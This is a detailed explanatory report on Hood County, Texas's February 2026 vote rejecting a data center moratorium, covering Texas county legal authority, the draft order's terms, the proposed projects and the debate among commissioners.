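# Hood County, Texas: the February 2026 vote against a data center moratorium, and whether Texas counties may impose one

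## Hood County, its government and the data centers proposed there

On February 10, 2026, the commissioners of Hood County, Texas, voted 3–2 against a six-month moratorium on new industrial development, which would have covered data centers. Dozens of residents had testified. While the commissioners were still meeting, a state senator from the Houston area published a letter asking the Texas attorney general to investigate counties that were considering such moratoriums, according to KERA's *Hood County rejects moratorium on new data centers, large developments despite pushback* (2026). The senator argued that Texas counties have no power to impose them. Whether this is true of Hood County, which has a development statute of its own, was disputed both before and after the vote.

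Hood County lies about 40 miles southwest of Fort Worth, and its county seat is Granbury. Its population grew from 28,981 in 1990, according to City Population's *Hood*, to 61,598 in the 2020 census, and USAFacts puts it at about 70,500 in 2025. Many residents are retired or close to it, and 26% were 65 or older in 2024, compared with 14% in Texas as a whole. People who moved there for quiet and open land make up much of the opposition to the data centers.

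Water is their other concern. The Brazos River runs through the county and fills the reservoir Lake Granbury. The Paluxy River, in the south, flows toward Dinosaur Valley State Park. Many residents depend on wells, as people told commissioners at a January 2026 hearing, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County gives conditional OK to data center but will consider moratorium*. At the same hearing Christine Leftwich, the county clerk and chair of a citizen advisory group called the development commission, described the watershed that needs protection as "this entire county". Her description matters because Subchapter K, the county's special statute, is a 1999 law about protecting that watershed.

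### What a Texas county may do

Each Texas county has a commissioners court, which despite its name is mainly a governing body. It sets the budget, maintains roads and signs contracts. Hill County's page *Commissioners' Court* describes the standard arrangement, in which voters across the county elect a county judge, who presides, and each of four precincts elects one commissioner, all for four-year terms. The judge also votes, so a motion needs three votes to pass when all five members are present.

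In February 2026 the county judge was Ron Massingill and the commissioners were Kevin Andrews, Nannette Samuelson, Jack Wilson and Dave Eagle. Texas Scorecard, a news site, describes the court as all-Republican, so the split over the moratorium did not follow party lines.

These five people have narrow powers. The Texas Supreme Court held in *City of San Antonio v. City of Boerne* (2003) that a commissioners court has only the powers that the state constitution or the legislature expressly gives it, plus implied powers, which are those it needs to carry out a duty they have assigned.

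That case shows how strictly the justices apply the rule. Two cities claimed authority over the same unincorporated land, which is land outside any city's limits. Boerne's claim depended on joining scattered properties, and two county commissioners courts had helped by petitioning Boerne to take in stretches of county road that connected those properties. The counties' authority supposedly came from a statute giving them "general control over all roads". The justices read that phrase in light of the specific powers listed next to it, such as laying out roads and building bridges, and limited it to public travel. The statute did not mention petitioning a city, and a county could provide safe roads without doing so. The petitions therefore exceeded the counties' power.

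*State v. Hollins* (2020) applied similar reasoning to a single county official. Chris Hollins, the clerk of Harris County, planned to send mail-ballot applications to every registered voter under 65, though Justia's *State v. Hollins (Per Curiam)* notes that only a fraction of them were eligible to vote by mail. Hollins argued that his duty to conduct early voting implied a power to distribute the forms. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed. According to the case summary by the legal research service Midpage, an implied power must be indispensable to an express one, and the mass mailing was only something the clerk wanted to do. The court also held that when the state sues over an ultra vires act (one beyond an official's legal powers), it only has to show that it will probably win to establish the irreparable harm needed for a temporary injunction. A county that misjudges its authority can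 therefore face a court order before any trial.

"Indispensable" is a stricter test than the one in the National Association of Counties' *County Government Overview*, which credits Texas counties with powers "reasonably implied" from what the legislature has granted. A development moratorium could easily pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. A pause might be a sensible way to gain time for writing new rules, but under the stricter test a county would have to show that it could not do its assigned job without one.

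The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 211. Municipal Zoning Authority* lets a city regulate "the location and use of buildings, other structures, and land" for business, industry, housing or other purposes, so a city can keep a factory out of a residential district. The Legislature's *Chapter 231. County Zoning Authority* instead grants counties zoning powers for specific places, beginning with part of Padre Island on the Gulf coast. Subchapter K of that chapter is the reason Hood County reviews development plans that most counties never see.

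The legislature has also granted counties some separate powers. In *Additional Duties and Responsibilities*, a training session for newly elected judges and commissioners, the lawyer Charles Kimbrough (2025) listed powers over subdivisions, floodplains and septic systems, and over particular businesses such as massage parlors, game rooms, junkyards and flea markets. Data centers are not on the list. County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials, calls land use authority in unincorporated areas "practically nonexistent".

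### The Bitcoin mine near Granbury

Some residents had already run into these limits. A Bitcoin mine, a large installation of computers that perform calculations to earn the cryptocurrency, stands beside homes outside Granbury. *Texas Lawmaker Pours Cold Water on County Moratorium for Data Center* (Funderburk, 2026) reports that the mine was completed in 2022 and that MARA, a Florida-based company also known as Marathon Digital, owns it. Neighbors have complained ever since of constant noise, which one county commissioner compared to "sleeping with a leaf blower under your pillow".

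The county said state law prevented it from adopting further noise rules. So in 2025 neighbors tried to incorporate about two square miles, with some 600 residents, as the city of Mitchell Bend, which could have passed a stricter noise ordinance. MARA sued in federal court to stop the election. The court dismissed the complaint just before the vote, but residents voted against incorporating, so the area stayed under county government.

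Residents who spoke against data centers in 2026 repeatedly brought up the mine. "I get to pay property taxes to be audibly assaulted," John Highsmith told commissioners in January, according to KERA's *Hood County gives conditional approval to 2,100-acre data center development after pushback* (2026). Residents also blame the mine's noise for health problems. These complaints don't establish how loud a data center would be on another site, with different equipment and at a different distance from the nearest house, but they do explain why few people were willing to wait and find out.

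### Why developers choose unincorporated land

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computer servers that store and process data. The servers need electricity around the clock and give off heat that must be removed, which many designs do by evaporating water. Most existing centers are for cloud storage. The newest and largest, which the industry calls hyperscale, hold thousands of servers for artificial intelligence. Developers describe the size of these centers by their electrical demand. One gigawatt is enough for about a million homes, according to a June 2026 comparison in The Texas Tribune.

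The Tribune counted 335 existing data centers in Texas that month and more than 248 planned ones. Unincorporated areas contain 12% of the existing centers and nearly half of the planned ones. Hood County had the sixth-most planned centers of any Texas county and the third-most per square mile.

Energy experts doubt that all the data centers proposed in Texas will be built. By May 2026, developers of large projects had asked the state's main grid operator for 439 gigawatts of connections, five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Data centers made up about 89% of that. A county still has to deal with an application even if the project never finds a tenant.

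Hood County has cheap land, available power and fiber-optic lines. It also has few local restrictions on business, and experts told the Tribune that this was drawing developers out of the cities. Greg Harrell, chair of the county Republican Party, said at a town hall that "we love liberty and love a lack of regulation" and that data centers were taking advantage of it.

The data centers could also bring the county tax revenue, though fewer permanent jobs than construction jobs. One company told commissioners that its project could add $5 billion to $20 billion to the tax base. Another proposal showed a workforce of 2,000 during construction and 220 once the center was running.

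A county can rarely refuse a project, so its bargaining power comes mostly from taxes. The first local proposal, called Project Patriot, reached the commissioners in July 2025 as a request for a letter of support and a property tax waiver. Its backers did not disclose that it was a data center, and an economic development official from Granbury said a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from answering questions. Massingill argued that the county had little authority over the business anyway and that a tax exemption might be the only leverage it would ever have. The commissioners court voted 3–1 to back the letter, with Samuelson opposed. Granbury later annexed the site, which put it under city rules.

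### The projects pending in early 2026

The number of proposals kept rising. Developers filed three plans in December 2025. When the county voted on February 10, The Texas Tribune reported at least four proposed data centers, and residents said they had heard of two more the night before. Texas Scorecard counted five applications by late February, and its article *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan* gave a reported total of seven by March 10. The Tribune counted eight in June, including Project Patriot. Together, the eight covered more than 7,600 acres (about 12 square miles), close to 3% of the county's land.

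Apart from Comanche Circle, the best documented proposal is Fort Spunky, which Pacifico Energy plans to develop across the Brazos from the residential community of Pecan Plantation. The Tribune gives its size as 862 acres and Texas Scorecard as more than 560. Two others, Project Red and Project Yellow, would take up 677 acres next to existing power plants. Project Panther, from the company behind Comanche Circle, would put four buildings on 300 acres, according to the *Sailfish* page of the industry database Baxtel. Of the seven plans that developers submitted to the county, six included no estimate of power use and two included no projection of water use.

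Comanche Circle is the largest of the proposed data centers and the one that brought residents to the courthouse. Its developer is Sailfish, a Florida-based real estate company led by Ryan Hughes. When Hughes announced the project in January 2025, the trade publication DCD reported that, if it found funding and customers, the 2,600-acre site would have nine data center campuses and five gigawatts of power, some from the grid and some from gas plants on the property. Sailfish was founded in 2023 and at the time had not yet delivered a data center. The site is near the town of Tolar and the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, which has a capacity of 2.4 gigawatts. At full size, the project would have needed about twice that much power.

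Sailfish Investors' *Comanche Circle Concept Plan* (2025), which the county received in December, covers a smaller area of 2,101.565 acres, all of it unincorporated. News reports in early 2026 used both acreages, but commissioners had the 2,100-acre plan before them. The power figure had also fallen by June 2026, when Hughes was describing up to three gigawatts for Comanche Circle and two smaller Sailfish projects combined.

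A concept plan is the first document in Hood County's review, before a detailed site plan and a permit. In its concept plan, Sailfish proposed to open the first building in 2027 and eventually employ 400 to 450 people. Buildings, roads and other hard surfaces would cover 33% to 46% of the site, or up to 962 acres. Private wells would be the main source of water, and the company would build its own wastewater plant.

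The plan did not say how much water the wells would have to supply in total. Residents warned of up to a million gallons a day. According to the minutes of a local water district's board meeting, Sailfish requested 95 million gallons to fill the system and 150,000 gallons a day afterward. Hughes later told the Tribune that the number given to the district was wrong and that all three projects would draw less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day. The highest of these daily figures is twenty times the lowest, though they don't measure quite the same thing. In January, the manager of the groundwater district told commissioners that Sailfish had not yet applied for the permits it would need and that the process would take at least a year, Paige Feild reported for Texas Scorecard.

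Commissioners took up the plan on January 13, 2026. Blakely Fernandez, a lawyer the county had hired, advised that state law gave them 30 days from submission to approve it, deny it or approve it with conditions, and recommended the last. Hughes maintained that the plan met the county's rules as they stood when Sailfish filed it. After about two hours of public comment, most of it hostile, the court voted 4–1 for conditional approval, with Eagle opposed. Sailfish had until February 27 to supply a drainage plan, details of wastewater treatment and power generation, and proof that it had water and would not harm the watershed. (Whether Sailfish had met those conditions was the main subject of a meeting that KERA (2026) covered in June.)

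The development commission had asked for something broader, a halt to all industrial concept plans until the county could write rules for them. Commissioners did not adopt the halt that day but voted unanimously to hold a February 10 public hearing on it.

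## What the proposed six-month pause would have done

The development commission had voted for that halt on December 30, 2025. It consists of a chair, who must be a public official in the county, and four other members. Its role is purely advisory under *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 231.227*, published by Public.Law, so only the commissioners could turn its recommendation into a rule. The members wanted a one-year moratorium on large projects, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Another big data center, ‘Comanche Circle,’ has North Texans ready*. The Star-Telegram reported that Leftwich told commissioners in January that the county had voted on a home-building moratorium in 1999.

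The commission's reason was that the county's rules did not address large industrial projects. The county adopted its Development Permit Regulations in 2000 and amended them in 2020 and 2023. The concept plan that Sailfish Investors filed for Comanche Circle illustrates the gap. In it, the company responded to a 20-item list that followed the regulations. It answered the items on residential density, house lot sizes and expected population by saying that the project was non-residential. It gave the same reason for not supplying a traffic study, and added that the project would generate fewer than 500 one-way trips. Whether that is correct depends on how the county counts trips, since the project would have 400 to 450 permanent employees. No item on the list concerned noise or electricity demand.

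By January 29 the Hood County Commissioners Court (2026) had a draft order for a pause of up to six months, half the length the commission had recommended. The order never took effect because commissioners voted the moratorium down. The draft describes the February 10 hearing in the past tense and says the order was "duly made and passed" that day, but the signature lines and the boxes beside the proposed findings are blank.

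### What staff would have had to refuse

Section 3 of the draft would have required county employees to refuse concept plans, site development plans and permit applications for industrial development. If a developer submitted one, staff would have returned it with the fee and a notice that the county was not accepting it. They would have been barred from reviewing it, scheduling a hearing or drafting conditions for approval. Anything an employee did in violation of these rules would have been void.

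Returning applications might also have helped the county with the 30-day deadline for deciding on a concept plan. The county could have argued that the 30 days do not start until it accepts an application, but a developer could have replied that they start the day the application arrives.

The draft's definition of industrial development covered many kinds of big commercial projects, including data centers and other large technology facilities, power plants, energy storage, mines, chemical plants, factories and warehouses. It set no minimum acreage, floor area or power demand, and it did not define "large". A gas plant supplying a data center would have counted, as would a big warehouse with no servers. A new Bitcoin mine would presumably have counted as a large technology facility.

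The pause would have bound only the county. State regulators could have kept considering air permits for power plants, and the groundwater district kept processing well applications. The district expected processing to take at least a year, so a developer could have used the six months to move its application forward.

### The work planned for the six months

If the pause had started on February 10, it would have ended by August 10, 2026, and the draft had no procedure for extending it. During the pause, environmental and planning consultants would have worked with the development commission on the county's strategic plan, regulations and land use districts. Hughes told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that Sailfish had picked a site in one of those districts, a Road Corridor District, which the county had designated for commercial growth.

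The commission was to propose rules on seven subjects:

- the share of a lot that a developer may occupy
- population density
- the size of buildings
- streets and roads
- water and wastewater facilities
- parks and recreational areas
- harm from inadequate water or wastewater facilities

Counsel Stack's *§ 231.223*, a copy of the part of Subchapter K on development regulations, opens with the same subjects in almost the same words. The drafters were evidently trying to stay within powers the county already had. The seven subjects don't include noise, although the recitals (the introductory "whereas" clauses) mention it. The Texas Tribune reported that the county would have studied energy demand, air quality and wildlife as well as water, but the draft's closest provision on energy was an instruction to make sure utilities were adequate for growth.

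The schedule would have been tight. The county would have had to publish a newspaper notice and post the proposed rules online for 30 days before a public hearing, which would have left less than five months to hire consultants and for them to do their work. If the new rules had not been ready by August, the pause would have expired and the old rules would have applied again.

Commissioners adopted stricter rules for large industrial projects in March without a pause, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). This weakens the argument that the county needed a moratorium to write rules. But a pause would still have stopped developers from filing plans under the old rules while the county wrote the new ones.

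One part of the order had no end date and would have outlasted the six-month pause. The draft amended a general finding in the regulations so that the county's authority under Subchapter K would include "the enacting of a moratorium on any type of development" until the county could adapt its rules to new and unforeseen types. Because the amendment was not limited to industry, future commissioners could have cited it to pause apartment buildings. But a county cannot create a power by writing it into its own regulations, so the amendment would have had force only to the extent that the statute allowed moratoriums.

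### The ten findings

The draft left ten findings for commissioners to make, with an instruction to check all that applied. In shortened form, they were that the pause:

- (a) was a reasonable way to fulfill the county's obligations under Subchapter K;
- (b) would let the county assess and reduce nuisances from industrial development, such as noise, odor, lighting and pollution;
- (c) was necessary to prevent an immediate threat to the watershed;
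- (d) fitted the county's duty to regulate the area around Lake Granbury and the Brazos that people from across the state use for recreation;
- (e) would let the county assess its floodplain as development changes it;
- (f) would let the county work out best practices for industrial wastewater facilities;
- (g) would let the county work with the groundwater district to prevent waste of groundwater;
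- (h) would let the two work together to prevent subsidence, the sinking of land as wells draw out the water beneath it;
- (i) responded to a real and substantial threat to public health and safety, and gave the county time to plan for it;
- (j) sufficiently advanced health and safety and imposed no greater burden than necessary.

Some of this has little to do with data centers. Finding (g) lists seven kinds of groundwater waste, including irrigation water that runs onto a neighbor's land. The likely explanation is the state's Private Real Property Rights Preservation Act, which requires governments to assess in writing how certain actions would burden private land. Counsel Stack's copy of the act exempts actions to prevent groundwater waste or subsidence, and any action that passes a three-part health and safety test. To pass, the action must respond to a real and substantial threat, be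 designed to "significantly advance" health and safety, and impose no greater burden than necessary. Findings (g) through (j) follow these exemptions closely, so by checking them, commissioners would have given the county grounds to argue that the act did not apply to the pause.

An action has to pass all three parts of the health and safety test, so the county would have needed both findings (i) and (j). Even then, the word in finding (j) was "sufficiently", while the word in the act is "significantly", and a developer's lawyer would probably have pointed out the difference.

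A checked box is also not evidence of a threat. According to the recitals, the county needed more study to understand what industrial development might do to health, safety and the watershed. That is hard to reconcile with findings that the threat was already immediate, real and substantial. Supporters could reasonably have argued for waiting because the effects were uncertain and the county can't easily undo a 2,100-acre campus, but that argument doesn't establish the threat.

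The county had a stronger argument that the burden was no greater than necessary, because the pause was short, spared pending applications and allowed waivers. The broad definition weakened that argument, because the order would have delayed warehouses as well as the data centers and power plants that alarmed residents.

The findings are also relevant to whether the county had the authority to impose the pause. Under the Texas Supreme Court's test, an implied power must be indispensable to an express one. Finding (a), that the pause was "reasonable", would not have met that test. Finding (c), that it was "necessary", comes closer, but the county would still have had to prove the necessity.

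### Waivers and the assessment of new rules

A developer whose application was returned would have had ten days to petition the development commission for a waiver. The developer could have claimed a right under an earlier application or development agreement, argued that the harms were not relevant to its site or project, or given another reason. The commission would have had another ten days to vote on a recommendation, and the county commissioners would have decided at the next meeting for which they could give proper notice.

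The grounds for granting a waiver were much narrower. The developer had to present credible evidence that the project was not industrial development, or that the delay would deprive it of a vested property right or of all economically viable use of its land. A vested right is one the law already protects, such as a right to continue under the rules in force when the developer applied. The economic test applies when a regulation leaves land with practically no use. So a developer could have petitioned by arguing that its data center would not harm the watershed, but commissioners could not have granted a waiver for that reason alone.

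A six-month delay would seldom have met the economic test, because an owner could still graze cattle on ranch land or sell it. Some developers didn't own their land yet. In January, Sailfish was under contract to buy its site from four owners, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. A claim based on vested rights would have been more promising.

A developer whose petition succeeded would have had 30 days to file a complete application. If it missed that deadline, or if the county denied the application under the existing rules, it would have forfeited its claims about vested rights and loss of use. A court might well have refused to enforce that forfeiture.

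The draft also required a takings impact assessment of the new permanent rules if they could amount to a taking, which is a government action that burdens private property so heavily that the government may owe the owner compensation. The commission and its consultants would have had to write the assessment using guidelines from the Texas Attorney General. Public.Law's *Tex. Gov't Code Section 2007.043* lists some of what it must contain: the purpose of the action, whether and how the action substantially advances that purpose, and the action's burdens on private property and benefits to society. The county would have posted the assessment online with the proposed rules for 30 days. The draft required no such assessment of the pause itself, which is probably why it included findings modeled on the exemptions.

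### Which projects the pause would have reached

The draft is unclear about how the pause would have affected plans that developers had already filed. Section 10.1.C would have exempted any complete application the county received on or before the date of the order's approval. Under section 10.2.A, plans the county had accepted before the pause would have proceeded under the old rules unless the developer chose the new ones. The county would also have suspended the two-year expiration of those concept plans on request. But under section 10.2.C, the county would not have accepted or approved industrial concept plans or site development plans during the pause, because it lacked the information to evaluate them. That section made no exception for earlier filings.

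Read literally, 10.2.C would have let a pending plan go through review but not be approved. More likely, it applied only to plans that the pause covered and gave the reason for refusing them. Otherwise the exemption would have had very little effect, and the county would have risked missing the 30-day deadline on plans it already held. KERA reported that Fernandez had also told commissioners in January that a moratorium could not affect Comanche Circle's concept plan, because the plan was midway through approval.

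Comanche Circle is an example of a project filed before February 10. The county stamped its concept plan as received on December 3, 2025, and conditionally approved it on January 13. Under the exemption, Sailfish could have sent in the missing information by its February 27 deadline, and commissioners could have voted on it during the pause. An opponent might have objected that the exemption covered only a "complete" application, and Feild described this one as incomplete. The draft did not define "complete," and the county would have had trouble arguing that the application was never complete because it had already accepted the plan and voted on it.

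The exemption applied to each application separately, so if Sailfish had filed a site development plan, the next stage, in May, staff would have returned it. Sailfish could then have sought a waiver, arguing that its concept plan had given it a vested right to continue. This might not have mattered much. KERA reported that commissioners were still considering in June whether Sailfish had met the conditions on its concept plan, so the pause would have delayed the project by about two months at most.

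If a developer had submitted its first concept plan on March 2, staff would have returned the plan and the fee. Unless the developer won a waiver, it would have had to wait until the pause ended, in August at the latest, and then apply under the county's rules at that time.

The pause could have applied to as many as four projects. The Texas Tribune counted three plans filed in December and four more between February and April. Some of the later four may have been filed shortly before the vote, and the draft would have exempted any of those that were complete. Developers had four weeks' notice of the hearing, and a complete application delivered that morning would still have been exempt.

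After the vote, The Texas Tribune reported that the moratorium could have affected four projects in early planning, including Comanche Circle. This is right only if "affected" includes delays at later stages, because three plans were already on file and the exemption would have let them continue through the first stage. The moratorium would not have applied to a project on land that Granbury had annexed, because the county's development rules cover only unincorporated land. Granbury's council had approved the annexation of nearly 2,000 acres on January 6, during a dispute over a data center proposal, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Granbury hid data center details, residents’ lawsuit alleges*.

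The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County’s proposed moratorium on data centers squashed by Texas senator* came closer to the draft's text when it described a pause on "any new projects". The moratorium would probably have let Comanche Circle's concept plan go ahead, although some residents hoped it would stop the project.

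## The hearing and vote of February 10

Hood County's regulations require a public hearing before commissioners can amend them, as the moratorium would have done. The Hood County Commissioners Court's draft order places the hearing in the Central Jury Room of the county justice center in Granbury. Residents lined the walls, and some who couldn't fit listened from outside the doors, The Texas Tribune reported. Nearly all of them wanted the moratorium, according to the Dallas Observer's *Moratorium Against Hood County Data Center Fails After Legal Threats*.

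Commissioners had already heard from Sailfish at a special meeting on January 29. KERA reported that Hughes asked them to "stop rewriting the steps in the middle of the game" and argued that the county had a duty to approve a project whose developer had followed the written steps. Govly's *Commissioner's Court January 29, 2026 Special Called Meeting* (2026), a brief summary on a site that tracks government business, lists failed motions to withdraw the conditional approval of Comanche Circle. At the same meeting, commissioners rescinded an earlier letter of support related to tax abatements for a project.

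On February 10, commissioners were considering further conditions on the Comanche Circle project as well as the moratorium, according to CBS News' *Hood County moratorium on AI, crypto facilities fails in 3–2 vote*. Sailfish declined to comment to the network.

### Testimony about water

Dianna Wright, who lives about two miles from the Comanche Circle site, told commissioners that wells are the only source of water for her home and livestock. Judy Hatch asked for a comprehensive study. Residents also said the site is part of the recharge zone of the Upper Trinity Aquifer, where rain soaks down and refills the groundwater, and warned that the project would pave more than 1,000 acres. Sailfish gave 962 acres as its maximum. If the residents are right about the recharge zone, the project could affect wells both by pumping and by covering the ground.

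The residents' best-known figure was that Comanche Circle would use up to a million gallons of water a day, enough for about 3,300 average households by the Tribune's conversion. Sailfish had asked the local water district for 150,000 gallons a day after the initial fill. Adding that fill, spread evenly over the seven years of construction, still brings the request to less than a fifth of what residents feared.

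Hughes later said that even this was too high, and that two nearby golf courses use more water per acre than the three Sailfish projects combined. The per-acre comparison makes Comanche Circle's water use look lower, though, because more than half of its 2,100 acres would have no buildings or pavement.

The news reports give no calculation for the million-gallon figure. Different cooling methods might explain much of the gap between the estimates, because a system that evaporates water needs far more than one that recirculates it. Rita Beving, a consultant for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objected that even with on-site recycling, the project could strain the aquifer and discharge water into the Paluxy River. The wide range of estimates was a good reason to want a study.

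Massingill answered that the data centers still had hurdles to clear, including approval from the groundwater district, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. He had a point, because on February 18 the board of another water supplier, the Acton Municipal Utility District, voted unanimously to deny service to the Fort Spunky project, Texas Scorecard reported. The project needed at most 20,000 gallons a day. But a water supplier decides only whether to provide water, and many of the residents' complaints were about other things.

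### Noise, light and property values

The Bitcoin mine was again the main example of noise. Its neighbors say the hum bothers pets and wildlife as well as people, and the Dallas Observer traces it to the mine's cooling fans. The comparison was reasonable because data centers also have to get rid of heat.

The main evidence on the other side came two weeks later, when Andrews described visiting a data center in Irving, a Dallas suburb, and being able to hold a conversation five feet from its roof, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County residents lose fight to temporarily pause data-center development*. One visit to one building is weak evidence. Comanche Circle would have many buildings and on-site gas plants, and its noise would depend on those plants as well as the cooling equipment.

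Wright told commissioners that she enjoys the dark skies at night and that the project would ruin her well-being. Harrell, the county Republican chair, had organized a trip to Stargate, a 4-million-square-foot artificial intelligence campus on about 1,000 acres in Abilene. At a town hall a week after the vote, he said the sheriff there had told him that the stars were no longer visible at night, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Hood County residents mobilize to rein in data centers*. Comanche Circle would cover about twice as much land as Stargate.

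Samuelson also went to Abilene and reported heavy traffic and hotels full of workers. She worried about what full hotels would do to tourism in Granbury. Traffic and crowding should ease when construction ends, but for Comanche Circle that could take seven years.

Residents also feared for their property values. This worry was plausible, but the news reports include no sales figures or appraisals, so there was little evidence either way.

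### Jobs, taxes and the developers' experience

The industry's case was mainly economic. Dan Diorio, vice president of state policy at the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told The Texas Tribune that the industry supported over 363,000 Texas jobs in 2023 and brought state and local governments $3.2 billion in taxes. Diorio also said companies were committed to being responsible neighbors.

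These are statewide totals from the industry. A count of jobs "supported" usually includes workers at suppliers and at shops where employees spend their wages, so it is much larger than the number of people working in data centers. Statewide totals also don't show how much of the benefit would reach a particular county.

The local job estimates are smaller. The concept plans for Comanche Circle and one other project each promised a few hundred permanent jobs. Beving predicted that a typical center would have as many as 1,000 jobs during construction and 100 or fewer afterward. But a lawsuit over Project Red and Project Yellow later put the jobs from those two projects at 60,000. The county has about 70,500 people, so that figure can't plausibly mean permanent jobs on the sites.

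Tax revenue was the better argument for the projects, but it depended on the county not abating the taxes. Chris Paulson told commissioners that big corporations "don't need any abatements", Texas Scorecard reported. In Abilene, local governments had agreed to abate 85% of Stargate's property taxes for ten years. On the same terms, a project that added $5 billion to $20 billion to Hood County's tax base would be taxed on only $750 million to $3 billion of it for the first decade. Commissioners could refuse an abatement with or without a moratorium.

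Another speaker, John Smith, told commissioners that neither Pacifico nor Sailfish had ever built a data center, and called both companies amateurs. He was right about Sailfish, at least as of early 2025. The criticism didn't apply to every project in the county, since the Dallas Observer reported that Amazon was backing one called Project Spectrum.

In *Hood County Residents Left Vulnerable as Commissioners Reject Data Center Moratorium*, a Public Citizen press release from the day of the vote, Beving pointed to financial trouble elsewhere in Texas. Investors had sued Fermi America, the developer of a project near Amarillo, for allegedly misleading them, and a company called RELLIS had filed for bankruptcy. Neither case involved a Hood County developer, but both suggested that the county should check a company's finances before counting on its taxes.

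The draft before the commissioners set a maximum of six months for the moratorium. The Dallas Observer wrongly reported "at least six months," and Public Citizen's release wrongly called the proposal a one-year moratorium. The one-year error is understandable, because the Fort Worth Star-Telegram had reported in January that the hearing would be on a one-year pause, and some speakers asked commissioners to extend the moratorium to a year.

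### The debate among the commissioners

Eagle, a lawyer who had been a commissioner for eight years, proposed the six-month pause. He argued that the 1999 law gave Hood County special powers to protect the watershed, and that this was why commissioners reviewed concept plans. He said the county could use the same law to intervene if industrial projects threatened the watershed. He also said voters were demanding that he do what he could to slow the projects.

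Samuelson agreed that the county needed time to understand what was coming, and told her colleagues, "There are times when you need courage." She and Eagle considered the existing rules too outdated to protect Lake Granbury's watershed from pollution and noise. In July 2025, Samuelson had opposed the letter of support for Project Patriot, warning about big industry and the loss of a small-town feel.

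Andrews and Massingill repeatedly said that Texas counties had little authority to restrict development, and that a moratorium could bring lawsuits the county could not afford. These are separate objections. If the county lacked the power, a commissioner who followed the law would have had to vote no even without the risk of a lawsuit. But if the law was merely unclear, commissioners had to decide whether a pause was worth the legal bills. Matt Long, a member of the development commission, had addressed that question in January, when he said he would rather deal with a lawsuit than the destruction of the land.

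Andrews relied more on the first objection. At the second vote, on February 24, he told residents that the county had hired the most qualified development lawyer it could, and that the short answer was no, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium, seeks attorney general's opinion* (2026). Massingill talked more about cost. He wanted the legislature to let counties impose moratoriums, so his vote was not against the idea itself.

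Wilson's reasons are harder to establish. KERA, The Texas Tribune, the Star-Telegram and Texas Scorecard reported his vote against the pause, but none quoted an explanation from him, and he did not respond to the Tribune's later requests for an interview. In October 2025 he had put a tax break for a data center on the agenda, though the item was removed before a vote. This suggests he was open to at least one project, but it does not show what he thought about the county's powers.

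Matthew Mills, the county attorney, was more definite. (The Dallas Observer called him Matt Wells, apparently by mistake.) He told commissioners that the law did not allow a moratorium, however much the people in the room wanted one, and that he was not trying to "cheerlead for data centers". He expected a court challenge. Commissioners were free to reject his advice, and Eagle and Samuelson did.

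### The letter and the vote

About eight hours into the meeting, Mills read out a letter to Attorney General Ken Paxton from Paul Bettencourt, the Houston-area senator who chairs the Senate Committee on Local Government, and Jared Patterson, a state representative from Frisco. In the subject line they called the moratorium illegal, and they based their argument partly on House Bill 2559, a 2025 law on city moratoriums that they had carried through the legislature. They asked Paxton to investigate counties that adopted a moratorium and to explore legal action.

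The letter had no legal force of its own, but commissioners took it as a warning. It also included an offer to consider new remedies for private parties harmed by a county's ultra vires acts. Massingill said the phrase was there to put everybody on notice and that he didn't like how Bettencourt had put it. Eagle called the letter "just a threat letter to us" and wondered aloud who was behind it. He said he had called Bettencourt several times but hadn't gotten a call back.

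Eagle also doubted that the timing was a coincidence. In one sense it clearly wasn't, because Bettencourt's social media post mentioned that Hood County was taking up the moratorium. But the county had scheduled the hearing four weeks earlier, so nobody needed inside information to know the date. Bettencourt said his office had heard about similar discussions in several counties, had begun drafting the letter weeks before, and had no contact with Hood County's commissioners before the vote, according to KERA News' *Hood County to consider another data center moratorium despite potential legal concerns* (2026). His account doesn't rule out a request from a developer or someone else, but there is no public evidence of one.

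Commissioners then rejected the moratorium 3-2, with Eagle and Samuelson voting for it and Andrews, Wilson and Massingill against. Texas Scorecard's *Lawmakers Respond to Hood County Data Center Controversy* reports that the letter was read after the vote. This is almost certainly loose wording, since Texas Scorecard's earlier report, the Tribune, the Star-Telegram and the Dallas Observer all report that commissioners learned of the letter shortly before they voted.

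Two other legislators took the residents' side later that day, after the vote. David Cook, a state representative running for the Senate seat that includes Hood County, said in a statement that he was disappointed with the vote. About two hours later Shelby Slawson, who represents the county in the state House, published her own letter to Paxton, arguing that Bettencourt and Patterson had overlooked the 1999 law. Before voting, commissioners had heard from only two legislators on the legal question, both on the same side and neither representing Hood County.

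After the February vote, Comanche Circle still had to satisfy the conditions on its concept plan. Commissioners did not approve the plan without conditions until June, when they voted 3–1, according to *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026). FOX 4's *Hood County moves ahead with data center construction despite resident concerns* was therefore premature in describing the February result as paving the way for a data center to be built.

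### Whether the letter decided the outcome

The pause needed three votes and got two. The letter therefore changed the result only if Andrews, Massingill or Wilson would otherwise have voted yes.

Several reporters gave the letter much of the credit for the defeat. The Tribune wrote that momentum "vanished instantly" when Mills revealed the letter, and the Star-Telegram's headline said the senator had squashed the proposal. The Dallas Observer reported that some commissioners had supported a pause in principle before legal concerns defeated it. But none of these reports identifies a third commissioner who had been ready to vote for the moratorium. The momentum may have been mostly in the audience, and the favorable remarks may all have come from Eagle and Samuelson.

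FOX 4 instead attributed the outcome to a warning from Mills. KERA News reported that he had pleaded against a moratorium for weeks because he feared the state would sue the county. That report came out on February 24, so some of those weeks may have come after the first vote. Still, in the Tribune's account of the meeting, Andrews and Massingill were already arguing that the county lacked authority before the letter came up, so it's unlikely that either was about to vote yes.

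The second vote suggests the same thing but doesn't prove it. By February 24 the three opponents had had two weeks to read Slawson's reply, and Cook came in person to urge them to act, but none of them changed his vote. Bettencourt's threat still stood, however, so the second vote doesn't show how they would have voted without it.

The letter probably made the fear of a lawsuit more concrete. Mills had been predicting that the state would sue, and the chair of a Senate committee was now asking the attorney general to consider suing. A suit by the state would also have been easier to win quickly than one by a developer, because of the rule on injunctions in *State v. Hollins*.

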